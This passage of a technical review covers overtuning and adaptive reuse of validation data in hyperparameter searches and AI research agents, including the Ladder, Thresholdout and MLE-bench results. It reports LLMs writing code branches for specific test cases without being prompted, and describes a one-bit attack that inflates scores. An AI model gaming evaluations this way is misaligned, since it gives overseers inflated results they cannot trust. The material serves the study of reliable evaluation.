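| ROC AUC instead of accuracy | × 2.06 | × 0.80 |
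| Log loss instead of accuracy | × 1.25 | × 0.46 |
| Neural network instead of Elastic Net | × 3.32 | × 3.38 |
| XGBoost instead of Elastic Net | × 3.81 | × 8.81 |
| CatBoost instead of Elastic Net | × 5.00 | × 14.8 |

ROC AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Log loss penalises a classifier for giving the correct answer a low probability. Elastic Net is a linear model, while XGBoost and CatBoost combine many decision trees.

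The learning algorithm had the largest effect. Elastic Net is the least flexible of the four and was the least prone to overtuning, which fits Cawley and Talbot's finding that a search can over-fit more when it has more settings to adjust. The order of the other three is less certain. In TabZilla and another of the seven collections, boosted trees like XGBoost were less prone to overtuning than neural networks.

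CatBoost's multiplier of 14.8 also needs careful interpretation, because relative overtuning divides by the possible gain from tuning and so looks large whenever that gain is small. The neural network did worst on test regret, which doesn't use this division. Averaged over the three metrics, its regret was 0.012 higher than Elastic Net's, while CatBoost's was 0.007 higher and XGBoost's was 0.004 higher.

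The analysis was exploratory and assumed that each factor's effect does not depend on the others, although the plots suggest that better validation helps flexible models most.

### Longer searches and Bayesian optimisation

Studies disagree about whether longer searches over-fit more. In *Analysing the Overfit of the auto-sklearn Automated Machine Learning Tool*, Fabris and Freitas (2019) ran auto-sklearn, which combines several good configurations into one model, for 30 hours on each of 17 datasets. It completed between 8 and 428 iterations per dataset. Fabris and Freitas expected the validation-test gap to be larger on datasets with more iterations, but the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant ($p = 0.23$).

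This is weak evidence against an effect. With 17 datasets, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.2 to 0.7. The comparison also mixes search length with dataset size. For instance, the search with 8 iterations used 43,500 training examples, and a dataset that large leaves little room for over-fitting however long the search runs. On the three datasets with the largest gaps, however, all with fewer than 1,100 training examples, the validation score rose during the search while the test score fell.

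Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn (2025), in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, tracked the gap during searches. On each of 64 datasets they ran random search and Bayesian optimisation 100 times, for 250 iterations each. At every iteration they measured the average gap of the newly proposed configuration, whether or not it became the incumbent. This excludes the winner's curse, because the search has not yet selected the configuration for its score. The average should stay near zero in random search, where proposals don't depend on earlier scores.

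With Bayesian optimisation, the average gap rose significantly over the search on 25 of 29 datasets with two classes, 16 of 19 with more classes, and 3 of 16 where the model predicted a number. On one two-class dataset with 500 validation examples, validation overstated the accuracy of the last proposals by about 0.8 points and that of the final incumbent by 2.2 points. Ten-fold cross-validation reduced these errors to 0.5 and 1.3 points.

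More validation data helped random search more than it helped Bayesian optimisation. With 100 validation examples, the gap after Bayesian optimisation was 1.1 times the gap after random search, and with 5,000 it was 3.3 times. Bayesian optimisation still found configurations with better test performance.

The gap can grow without the search choosing a worse configuration, as search A shows. But in the 500-configuration searches that Schneider and colleagues analysed, the odds of overtuning also rose. By their model, the odds roughly doubled between the start and the end of the search, levelling off after about three quarters of it.

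The same data include searches of 250 configurations with two Bayesian optimisers, HEBO and SMAC. Compared with random search, the odds of overtuning were 9% higher with HEBO and 21% higher with SMAC, but when overtuning occurred, relative overtuning was about a quarter smaller with both. Part of this reduction may arise because Bayesian optimisation usually finds larger improvements, so the same loss is a smaller fraction of the improvement. Test regret was 0.002 lower with HEBO than with random search, and about the same with SMAC.

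The bachelor's thesis *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning* (Agbaria, 2026) found the opposite pattern when tuning the settings for fine-tuning four small pre-trained language models on two tasks. In 480 searches of 30 trials each, the Bayesian optimiser TPE overtuned more than random search. The average loss was small in both tasks, about 0.28 points of accuracy with 1,257 validation examples and 0.04 points with 8,980. The thesis measured the loss in accuracy points instead of as a share of the possible improvement, which may explain some of the disagreement. It reports no significance tests.

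### Cross-validation and reshuffled splits

Five-fold cross-validation uses every example for validation once, so its score depends less on how the data are split. Compared with a single split, it lowered the average validation-test gap by 0.020 and test regret by 0.006. Much of the inflation it removed therefore hadn't affected which configuration was chosen. Repeating the procedure five times increased these reductions only to 0.028 and 0.007, and it required 25 training runs per configuration instead of five. Schneider and colleagues suggest saving computation by dropping weak configurations after a few folds.

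Nagler and colleagues studied a method that needs less computation, in which the search draws a new random split into training and validation data for every configuration. The usual practice is to score all configurations on the same split to keep the comparison fair, but a fixed split can favour a whole group of similar configurations. If the validation examples happen to suit high learning rates, every configuration with a high learning rate gets a score that is too high, and all the better configurations may lose to them. With new splits, luck varies from one configuration to the next, so at least one of the good ones is likely to score well.

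Their model treats the validation error as true error plus noise, $\hat\mu(\lambda) = \mu(\lambda) + \varepsilon(\lambda)$. For two different configurations, the noise has covariance

$$\text{Cov}\big(\varepsilon(\lambda), \varepsilon(\lambda')\big) = \tau^2 K(\lambda, \lambda')$$

Here $K$ measures how similarly the choice of validation examples affects the two configurations. With a fixed split, $\tau^2 = 1$. With new splits, $\tau^2$ equals the share of data used for validation, so an 80/20 split reduces the covariance to a fifth. In cross-validation, reshuffling the folds leaves $\tau^2$ at 1 because every example is used for validation anyway, so reshuffling should make almost no difference.

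Reshuffling has two opposing effects, which appear in a bound on the expected regret:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mu(\hat\lambda) - \mu(\lambda^*)\big] \le \sigma\sqrt{d}\,\big[8 + B(\tau) - A(\tau)\big]$$

In this formula $\hat\lambda$ is the selected configuration, $\lambda^*$ the best one, $\sigma$ the amount of noise and $d$ the number of hyperparameters. $B$ reflects the chance that a poor configuration is selected by luck, and $A$ the chance that a good one is. Reshuffling increases both. The bound is too loose to predict actual losses, but it indicates when reshuffling should help. Reshuffling helps when many configurations are almost equally good and the noise differs between neighbouring configurations, but it hurts when the noise raises or lowers all scores together, because a fixed split then already ranks the configurations correctly. Simulations with 10,000 repetitions per setting confirmed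 this pattern.

In the experiments with ROC AUC, a reshuffled single split gave about the same final test performance as ordinary five-fold cross-validation, with a fifth of the training runs. It also narrowed the difference between random search and Bayesian optimisation. With log loss, reshuffling rarely helped and usually made results worse on small datasets.

The later reanalysis also found that reshuffling helps only in some settings. Across all metrics and validation methods, it had no significant effect on test regret. For a single split scored by ROC AUC, it cut the odds of overtuning by 23% and test regret by 0.006. In that setting, the validation-test gap grew by 0.055 because independent random errors inflate the best of 500 scores more. This makes the winner's validation score even less suitable for reporting than usual, but a researcher who rejected reshuffling because of the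 gap would be rejecting a method that selects better configurations.

### Stopping early and choosing more cautiously

If a search tends to replace its best incumbent with a worse configuration, stopping sooner seems an obvious remedy. In 2022, Makarova and colleagues proposed a rule for Bayesian optimisation that stops the search when the largest improvement plausible under the surrogate model is smaller than the standard deviation of the incumbent's cross-validation error.

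Schneider and colleagues added this rule to HEBO, with five-fold cross-validation. The odds of overtuning fell by 42%, and relative overtuning, when present, fell by 24%. But final test performance usually hardly changed, and it was worse nearly as often as it was better. Stopping early prevents the search from leaving a good incumbent, but also from finding a better one. The rule also depends on an estimate of the noise, and there is no unbiased estimate of the variance of a cross-validation score. The rule's clearer benefit in this test was that it saved computing time.

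A search can instead run to the end and select the final configuration more cautiously, for example by the surrogate's predicted score (its posterior mean) rather than the observed score. The main evidence for this is still Lévesque's 2018 experiment, which tuned only support vector machines. Nagler and colleagues didn't use this rule in their Bayesian searches, so their data can't show how well it works for other models.

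Another option is to keep a separate selection set out of the search and use it only to choose among the configurations the search found. The search then cannot adapt to the data used to pick the winner. In Lévesque's experiment, however, a separate selection set worsened performance on new data because it left less data for the search. Whether AI research agents should use one depends on how much data they can spare.

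ML-Plan, an AutoML tool, searches with part of the training data and then re-evaluates the best candidates on all of it, so it doesn't permanently give up any data. The second score is only partly independent of the first because the two share examples.

In 1997, Andrew Ng proposed a more unusual rule that passes over the configuration with the lowest validation error. It estimates how many configurations a search can compare before over-fitting sets in, and uses that estimate to set how far down the ranking to choose. On noisy artificial data, this did better than choosing the configuration with the lowest error. With less noise, it was too conservative and sometimes did worse.

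### Tuning that nobody counts

These remedies apply to choices the researcher recognises as part of the search. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, point out that researchers often tune data preparation without noticing. They may search by hand, trying several ways of filling in missing values or selecting input features, checking the score after each attempt and keeping the best. A paper that reports only the automated search that followed understates the number of trials and may overstate the model's performance.

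Cross-validation may not catch this, because researchers often prepare the whole dataset once before splitting it. If they fill gaps in a column with its average over all the examples, that average includes the validation examples, so information from them reaches the training data in every fold. To prevent this, researchers have to repeat the preparation in each fold, using only that fold's training examples. Only steps that treat each example separately, such as taking a logarithm, are safe before the split, and only if they come before any step that calculates something from the whole dataset.

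Karpathy's autoresearch keeps the agent from tuning data preparation by putting it in a file that must not change during the search. If the user edits that file between runs in response to the last score, the user is tuning by hand, and the agent's log of experiments doesn't include those edits.

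## How much repeated feedback reveals about the validation data

Adaptive reuse means using earlier scores to decide what to try next, then scoring it on the same validation examples. A user does this by editing the data preparation after seeing a score, and so does every search method that uses its earlier results. An agent may do it hundreds of times in two days. The more information the feedback contains about the validation examples, the more this reuse can inflate a score. Whoever runs the evaluation can count that information.

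### Why reuse breaks the usual guarantee

A validation error is an average over $n$ examples. If nobody used those examples to choose the model $h$, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average $\hat R(h)$ can stray from the true error $R(h)$:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat R(h) - R(h)| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

The margins below hold for independent examples from one source and for any loss between 0 and 1, such as counting each mistake as 1. With 5,000 examples, a model's validation error is within 1.9 percentage points of its true error with 95% probability. If a researcher writes down $k$ models in advance, then by the union bound, the probability that at least one model's validation error falls outside a given margin is at most $k$ times as large as for a single model. Covering 1,000 models at once with 95% probability therefore widens the margin only from 1.9 to 3.3 points.

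In a search, the second configuration depends on the first score, which depends on the validation examples. Those examples are no longer a fresh sample for the second model, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to that model's score.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that exploits repeated feedback. A contestant predicting hidden yes/no labels submits many lists of random guesses, keeps those that score 50% or better on the leaderboard, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. The kept lists match the hidden labels slightly more than half the time, and voting combines these small advantages. On a leaderboard of 4,000 labels, a vote built from 400 random lists would score about 57%, while the best single list would average only 52.3%. On any other labels, the vote's expected score is 50%. With $k$ submissions and $n$ labels, the inflation grows roughly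 with $\sqrt{k/n}$, much faster than the $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$ for models chosen in advance.

An analyst can do similar damage in good faith. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 input features that were pure noise. The analyst kept only features whose correlation with the label was clearly positive in both sets or clearly negative in both. A classifier built from the 500 strongest scored over 63% on the held-out examples, although no classifier could average better than 50% on new data. The score was too high because the held-out examples had also helped pick the features. Cross-validation would not have helped, because it too would have used the same data for picking features and scoring the classifier.

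### Counting the possible replies

Dwork and colleagues recover a guarantee by counting the models that the feedback could lead to. Suppose everything in the search except the validation data is fixed, including the training data, the seeds and the randomness in any LLM's output. The first proposal is then always the same. The second depends only on the feedback on the first, the third on the feedback on the first two, and so on. The search is a tree that branches with each piece of feedback, and in principle someone could write down the model at the end of every branch before seeing any validation data. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to each of those models, and the union bound covers all of them.

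If the search could end on $M$ different models, the probability that any of them strays by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Replies that carry $b$ bits in total can lead to at most $2^b$ models, so $\ln M$ is at most $b\ln 2$. This description-length bound holds wherever the proposals come from, including random search, an LLM agent or a deliberate attacker.

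The margin depends heavily on the precision of the replies. With 50 experiments on 5,000 validation examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is 6.2 points if each reply is a single bit, and 20.7 points if each reply is the exact accuracy, which can take 5,001 values. Rounding the scores reduces the leak only if the rounding is coarse. In 2015 Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, rounded to five decimal places, which would not have stopped the voting attack.

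### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to release fewer scores. The organiser chooses a step size $\eta$ and handles each submission as follows:

1. Compute the submission's error on the leaderboard data.
2. If it is lower than the best published error by more than $\eta$, publish it, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best error again.

Most submissions thus reveal only that they were not a clear improvement. Since errors lie between 0 and 1, there can be at most about $1/\eta$ improvements. A list of when the improvements came and what was published each time captures everything that $k$ submissions revealed, and takes roughly $(1/\eta)\log_2(4k/\eta)$ bits.

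A larger step reveals less about the validation data but makes the leaderboard coarser. The two sources of error balance when $\eta$ is about $\sqrt{\ln(kn)/(\eta n)}$, so the total error is of order $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. The number of submissions enters only through its logarithm. No method can achieve an error below order $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) narrowed the gap with a randomised version whose error falls as $n^{-0.4}$ instead of $n^{-1/3}$. The guarantee covers only the best score so far, which is enough for a leaderboard.

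For practical use, Blum and Hardt gave a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size. It publishes a score when the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. Under the voting attack, its bias stayed within the range expected from chance. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the ranking hardly differed from Kaggle's own. The Ladder would therefore have done no harm there, but the test can't show a benefit because the contest had little over-fitting to prevent.

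*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a vulnerability in the method that causes severe over-fitting when the leaderboard sample is small. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies leaderboards that track the best result under every weighting of several criteria. Over an intermediate range, the extra test data that adaptive submissions require grows exponentially with the number of criteria. A search that receives feedback on five metrics can therefore need far more validation data than one that receives a single score.

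### One bit per experiment

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses a stricter ladder for research agents. The ladder tells the agent only whether its new model beat the best so far. The search stops after 50 experiments or seven improvements, whichever comes first.

The first model always counts as an improvement, because there is nothing to beat. The model at the $j$-th improvement depends on the validation data only through the positions of the other $j-1$ improvements among the remaining 49 experiments, so there are $\binom{49}{j-1}$ possibilities. Dividing a failure probability of 5% equally among the seven improvements gives, for 5,000 validation examples,

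$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln\!\big(2\binom{49}{j-1}\cdot 7/0.05\big)}{2\cdot 5000}}$$

| Improvement | Possible feedback histories | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 |
| 3rd | 1,176 | 3.6 |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| 5th | 211,876 | 4.2 |
| 6th | 1,906,884 | 4.5 |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

All seven margins hold at once with 95% probability. The number of histories rises to 14 million while the margin only doubles, because the formula takes the square root of the logarithm of the count. Experiments that failed to improve on the incumbent add very little to the margin.

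A margin of 4.7 points is still wide for a search whose late improvements may be worth a few tenths of a point. Reducing it to half a point would take about 440,000 validation examples. For accuracies well above 50%, Bertran and colleagues use a sharper inequality than Hoeffding's. On CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, the agent reached 94% accuracy with 5,000 validation examples, and the sharper inequality narrowed the interval from 4.7 points on either side to 2.5 below and 2.0 above. The bound holds only if the researcher sets the limits of 50 and seven before seeing the results.

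### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues protect held-out data in another way, with random noise. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, works with a training set, which the analyst can study freely, and a held-out set, which the analyst can't see. The analyst submits a model, and the algorithm does the following:

1. Compute the model's average score on each set.
2. If the two averages differ by less than a threshold, to which the algorithm adds a little noise, return the training average.
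3. Otherwise, return the held-out average plus noise and deduct one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, stop answering.

The analyst therefore learns very little from the held-out set as long as the training score is about right. The noise provides differential privacy, a property first developed to protect personal records. Changing any one example barely changes the probability of any reply, so the analyst can't learn the oddities of particular examples from the replies. The number of queries can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that the number of over-fitted queries grows more slowly than the square of that size.

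In the simulation with noise features, Thresholdout with a threshold of 0.04 kept the analyst from over-fitting the held-out set. When 20 of the features carried a weak signal, the analyst still found a good classifier. The proof requires stricter settings than the experiment used, so the experiment is evidence that the method can work with less data than the theorem requires.

Using the training score is a problem for configuration searches because a large neural network often fits its training data much better than new data. The gap between its training score and its score on the protected data would then exceed the threshold in nearly every experiment, using up the budget. But the proof doesn't depend on where the first estimate comes from, so an ordinary validation set could replace the training set. The search could then adapt to that set, and would receive a score from the protected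 data only when the scores on the two sets differed by more than the threshold.

### Very small evaluation sets

Some agent searches score every candidate on only a few test cases, such as three sizes of the same problem. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, worked out what can be guaranteed in such a search. With $N$ test cases drawn at random, scores that span a range $B$, $k$ bits of feedback and a failure probability $\beta$, no measured score exceeds the true average by more than

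$$r = B\sqrt{\frac{(k+1)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\beta$. For ten rounds with one bit each, three test cases and $\beta = 0.05$, $r$ is 1.33 times the whole score range. The guarantee is empty, since no score can be inflated by more than its range. Bringing the margin down to a tenth of the range would take about 530 test cases. Gallego's own search returned detailed measurements for every case, about 1,920 bits over ten rounds, and would have needed about 67,000.

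An empty guarantee doesn't mean the scores are inflated, so Gallego also proved a lower bound, which shows how much inflation one-bit replies can cause. Suppose the test cases fall into $m$ equally likely groups, and a program can recognise each group and do better or worse on it by $\sigma$. The attacker pairs the groups and, for each pair, asks whether a program that does better on the first group and worse by the same amount on the second beats a neutral program. The answer shows which group is more common in this test set. The final program does better on the more common group in every pair and worse on the other.

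Its true average is exactly that of the neutral program, because both groups in a pair are equally likely in general. Its measured score is higher by an expected amount of at least

$$\frac{\sigma}{8}\sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}$$

after $m/2$ one-bit replies. This grows with the square root of the number of bits per test case, as the upper bound does, so nobody can improve the upper bound by more than a constant factor. With 48 test cases in 12 groups and the largest possible $\sigma$, six replies are enough to inflate the score by at least 3% of its range. In simulation the inflation was 14%. Gallego checked the proofs in Lean, a proof-checking language, taking two classical inequalities as given.

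The attack requires programs to identify which test they are running, which is easy for code that reads the problem size as an input. In Gallego's experiments with GPU programs, LLMs wrote branches for particular test cases without being prompted to.

A third theorem covers test cases drawn from a range so wide that no single value is likely. If a program can name at most $L$ values and each has probability at most $\mu$, the expected inflation is at most $2\sigma L\sqrt{\mu/N}$. With 2,048 test cases whose sizes come from about 100,000 possible values, a program that names 128 of those values can gain at most $0.018\sigma$. The simulated attack gained about $0.14\sigma$ when the cases fell into 128 recognisable groups. The protection fails if the program recognises ranges of values instead of single ones, since a few ranges can cover every case. In Gallego's simulation, an attack based on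 ranges recovered most of the inflation.

### What happened to heavily reused benchmarks

By these bounds, years of tuning by researchers should have put the most popular public benchmarks at risk of severe over-fitting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. They repeated the original collection procedures to build new test sets of 2,000 and 10,000 images, and rescored published models on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

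A drop like this can have several causes. Recht and colleagues write the difference between a model's error on the old test set $S$ and the new one $S'$ as

$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_D)}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(L_D - L_{D'})}_{\text{change of source}} + \underbrace{(L_{D'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{sampling error}}$$

where $D$ and $D'$ are the sources of the old and new images. Sampling error was at most about a point on ImageNet, far too small to explain the drop. To separate the other two, they compared older and newer models. The newer ones came after more years of tuning on the same images, so if adaptivity were to blame, they should have lost more. They lost less. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet, while the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. An extra point on the old ImageNet set went with 1.1 extra points on the new one, and on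 CIFAR-10 with 1.7. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

The argument is good evidence that the progress was real, but weaker evidence that there was no inflation, because inflation shared by every model would not change the ranking or the slope.

Kaggle contests allow a cleaner test, because the organisers split one test set into a public part, used for scores during the contest, and a private part, used for the final ranking. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared public and private scores in over one hundred contests and found little evidence of substantial over-fitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025), a review of 15 years of contests, found that the two scores generally rose and fell together, though with considerable variance.

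These results don't extend to every benchmark. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning every model in a comparison on the test set as common practice, and notes that no earlier study had isolated its effect. Small test sets are also easier to over-fit. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the ARC Prize, a contest in abstract reasoning, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024, and its organisers acknowledged the risk of over-fitting. With 100 tasks, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of nearly 14 points even for a single system chosen in advance.

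### Short recipes as an explanation

Blum and Hardt suggested that over-fitting is milder in practice than in theory partly because researchers who adopt a new method only when it clearly beats the old one are in effect running the Ladder algorithm. Others have pointed out that competing models make similar mistakes, so a thousand submissions may over-fit only as much as far fewer dissimilar ones would. Bertran and colleagues tested a third explanation, that successful methods have short descriptions. Even if a researcher has seen thousands of scores, a final recipe that fits into a sentence a competent colleague could follow can contain only a sentence's worth of information from the test set.

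An AI agent is convenient for testing this because an experimenter can start a fresh copy that remembers nothing. Bertran and colleagues used copies of Claude Opus in three roles. An explorer searched for a good model for up to several hundred iterations and saw the model's validation score at each one. A compressor read the explorer's records and wrote a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A reproducer then built a model from that prompt and the training data, without access to the explorer's code or the validation data. The eight datasets covered tables, images, text and the training of reward models, which score an AI system's answers.

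The explorers improved on their best validation score 41 times. In 38 of these cases, the model built from a 32-token prompt came within 5% of the explorer's validation result or beat it. The three failures were two ImageNet models and one CIFAR-10 model. Prompts of 64 tokens also succeeded in 38 cases. On the six datasets where the team tested an empty prompt, reproducers reached only about the level of the explorer's first attempt, so the prompts did carry useful information. In one language-modelling run, the explorer's recipe had about 30 non-default choices and could still be compressed to 16 tokens. At eight tokens, the prompt left out the batch size and other details, and performance fell sharply.

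The explorers' scores on separate test data also stayed close to their validation scores on all eight datasets, which is more direct evidence that these searches over-fitted little. The compression result is coarser, because for a model with 94% accuracy its 5% allowance is 4.7 points, more than many late improvements add. A 32-token prompt also does not give a tight formal guarantee. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, the description-length bound has a margin of nearly 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely when most are gibberish.

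In the second experiment, the explorers received only the one-bit reply. On all eight datasets, their test performance, averaged over three runs each, matched or slightly exceeded that of explorers that saw full scores. On the five classification datasets, where the bound applies, the gap between validation and test accuracy was at most 1.9 points and always within the margin. Some of the intervals for early and late models did not overlap, so the bound confirmed that the agent had made real progress. The agents apparently needed little of the extra information in the numerical score. If that holds for other tasks, a one-bit reply limits how much information leaks from the validation data without reducing performance.

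### The stress test

If short recipes explain the lack of over-fitting, gains from over-fitting should disappear under compression. To check this, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the validation examples and labels and told them to maximise validation performance by any means. On several tasks, the researchers also made over-fitting easier by using smaller validation sets or wrong labels. The explorers trained on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on separate test data.

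Reproducers with a 128-token prompt failed to match the explorer at each of these 38 checkpoints. They also failed at six of the other 64, so the test detected every over-fitted model with a false-alarm rate of 9%.

Over-fitting by training on the validation set is closer to cheating than to the slow adaptation that the theory describes. A reproducer without the validation data could not reproduce the resulting gain even from a perfect description. The test therefore shows that compression exposes large gains of this kind, but not whether it would expose a one-point gain from 500 rounds of legitimate tuning. False alarms would also matter more in ordinary use, because if only 5% of models were over-fitted, nearly two in three alarms would be false.

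### Information the bounds don't count

Every bound of this kind assumes that information about the validation data reaches the model only through the replies. But an LLM may have been trained on the validation examples, and it can then choose a configuration that suits them without any feedback. The compression test would not detect memorised labels either, because the explorer and the reproducer are copies of the same model and have memorised the same labels.

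Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this happened. The explorers improved gradually, and the reproducers did worse with very short prompts. Both are evidence that the agent didn't know the best recipe from the start. It could still have partly remembered a public dataset, for example which model designs score well on it. The team also barred pretrained models on tasks such as ImageNet, since weights from elsewhere may already contain information about the validation data. They acknowledge that a dataset collected after the LLM's training ended would be a better test.

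A user's edits between searches can also carry information about the validation data, so the count of possible histories has to include any earlier search on the same validation set and whatever the user learned from it.

The bounds also require independent examples and a score with fixed limits. Classification accuracy has fixed limits, but bits per byte, the score used in Karpathy's autoresearch, has no fixed upper limit, and neighbouring passages of text are not independent. Bertran and colleagues therefore report intervals only for their five classification tasks, and these intervals apply only to new examples from the same source.

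## Validation and test results of AI research agents

Bounds on feedback describe the worst case. In experiments with real agents, anywhere from a small share to all of a validation gain has disappeared on test data.

Much of the evidence comes from MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 past Kaggle competitions. An agent receives a competition's task and labelled data, builds a model and submits predictions for test examples whose labels it can't see. It earns a bronze, silver or gold medal if its test score would have ranked high enough on the competition's leaderboard.

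### The cost of choosing by validation score

In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran four agents on 22 of these competitions, mostly simpler ones, for 24 hours each. In each agent, an LLM writes scripts that train a model and score it by five-fold cross-validation on the labelled data. The agent keeps revising earlier scripts until time runs out, then submits the one with the best validation score.

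The four agents differ in which script they revise next. AIDE (an earlier system) and a version of it with better prompts are both greedy, meaning that they always revise the best script so far. The third agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which sometimes returns to a weaker script in case revising it leads to a better one, and the fourth uses evolutionary search.

As AIDE's runs went on, its validation scores implied more and more medals, but its actual medal rate on the test data levelled off and even fell slightly.

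To measure the effect of this mismatch, Toledo and colleagues let the agents choose solutions by test score, which no real contestant could do. When only the final choice used test scores, medal rates rose by 9 to 11.6 percentage points, depending on the agent (the paper's introduction gives the range as 9 to 13). This is a large gain, given that the agents' best ordinary medal rate was about 47%. When test scores guided the whole search, the total gain was 9.4 points for tree search, 12.4 for evolutionary search, and 15 and 16.6 for the two greedy agents.

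For tree search and evolutionary search, the whole loss came from the final choice of script, because the searches had found better scripts but did not submit them. The greedy agents also lost performance during the search, probably because an agent that always builds on its top script can waste hours on one that scored well only by chance.

No practical selection rule could recover all of these points, because test scores are noisy too. Suppose an agent has three equally good scripts, each with an independent 40% chance of a medal. Choosing among them by test score would raise that chance to 78%. Scripts from the same search tend to make similar errors, so the real effect is much smaller, but some of the 9 to 13 points must be due to this kind of luck. Luck must also explain part of another result in the paper, that submitting the top three scripts by validation score and counting the best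 of them on the test set improved performance by about 10%.

### Hidden Consistent Evaluation

Many of the same researchers then built a new agent with a stricter scoring procedure, which Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, call Hidden Consistent Evaluation. The agent runs an evolutionary search in which eight LLM workers, each with its own graphics processor, revise candidates in parallel. The scoring works like this:

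1. Before the search, the researchers split the labelled data at random into 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for the final choice. Every candidate in every run uses the same split.
2. The workers receive the training part with its labels. They never see the labels of the other two parts.
3. When a worker submits a candidate, a separate program runs it in a clean environment and scores it on the search part. The worker learns only the score.
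4. After the search, the program selects the candidate with the best score on the selection part, which has had no influence on the search.
5. The selected candidate's predictions on the competition's test set give the reported result.

In the older arrangement, agents chose their own validation splits and their own code calculated the scores, so a mistake in that code could misdirect a search. The paper gives an example from a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers a user preferred. An agent's script stored the true outcomes as text but set the scoring function to expect the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function then returned a log loss of 0.0, a perfect score, for any predictions.

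AIRA2's selection rule shows how much damage such a score can do. With $N$ candidates, the program picks the one ranked $r$ as a starting point for the next revision with probability

$$p(r) \propto (N - r + 1)^{5}$$

In a population of 20, the top candidate is the starting point about 26% of the time, compared with 5% if all had equal chances. If the agents scored themselves, a candidate with a false perfect score would keep the top rank for the rest of the search and become the final submission.

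Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the procedure on 30 MLE-bench competitions of varied difficulty, with three runs of 72 hours each. They compared the full system with a version in which the agents chose their own splits and reported their own scores. Their main measure was the percentile rank, the percentage of other leaderboard entries that a submission would beat.

| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
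|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile rank, hidden evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Percentile rank, self-reported scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Any medal, hidden evaluation | 38.9% | 57.8% | 61.1% |
| Any medal, self-reported scores | 29.7% | 46.5% | 47.5% |
| Gold medal, hidden evaluation | 20.0% | 32.2% | 36.7% |
| Gold medal, self-reported scores | 12.9% | 30.7% | 32.7% |

These figures come from the paper's table of results. The difference in percentile rank is 15.0 points after 24 hours and 19.7 after 72 in the table, but 13.0 and 18.4 in the paper's text.

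After three hours, the version with hidden evaluation was already 16.5 points ahead in percentile rank of the version with self-reported scores. Both improved by similar amounts over the next 21 hours. The version with self-reported scores then stalled, but the stall accounts for less than five points of the final difference. Most of the harm from self-reported scores therefore came in the first three hours, when there had been little time to over-fit by repeated tuning.

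After 24 hours, the two versions won gold at nearly the same rate, although their average percentile ranks were 15 points apart. Slight over-fitting in every competition should have lowered the gold rate too, since the margins at the top are narrow. A smaller number of very bad submissions, such as the scoring bug would produce, fits these results better, though averages can't prove it.

Hidden evaluation has drawbacks. The agent trains on only 80% of the labelled data, and the researchers did not retrain the winner on the rest before submitting it. Someone also has to prepare the splits for each new task.

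### Was the earlier decline noise or over-fitting?

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation, rather than over-fitting to the validation data, caused the decline seen in earlier agents. They argue that if AIRA2 had been over-fitting its search data, choosing the final candidate by its score on those data should have given worse test results as the search went on. Instead, test results improved throughout the 72 hours. Choosing by the score on the unseen selection data made only a marginal difference. Even choosing by the test scores would have gained only about 4 percentile points after 24 hours, and slightly less after 72.

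This is good evidence that AIRA2 over-fitted its search data very little in three days. It is weaker evidence about the earlier agents, whose code had access to the validation labels and could train on them or tune to them. Hidden evaluation removes that access, so if over-fitting is absent afterwards, there may never have been any, or hiding the labels may have stopped it.

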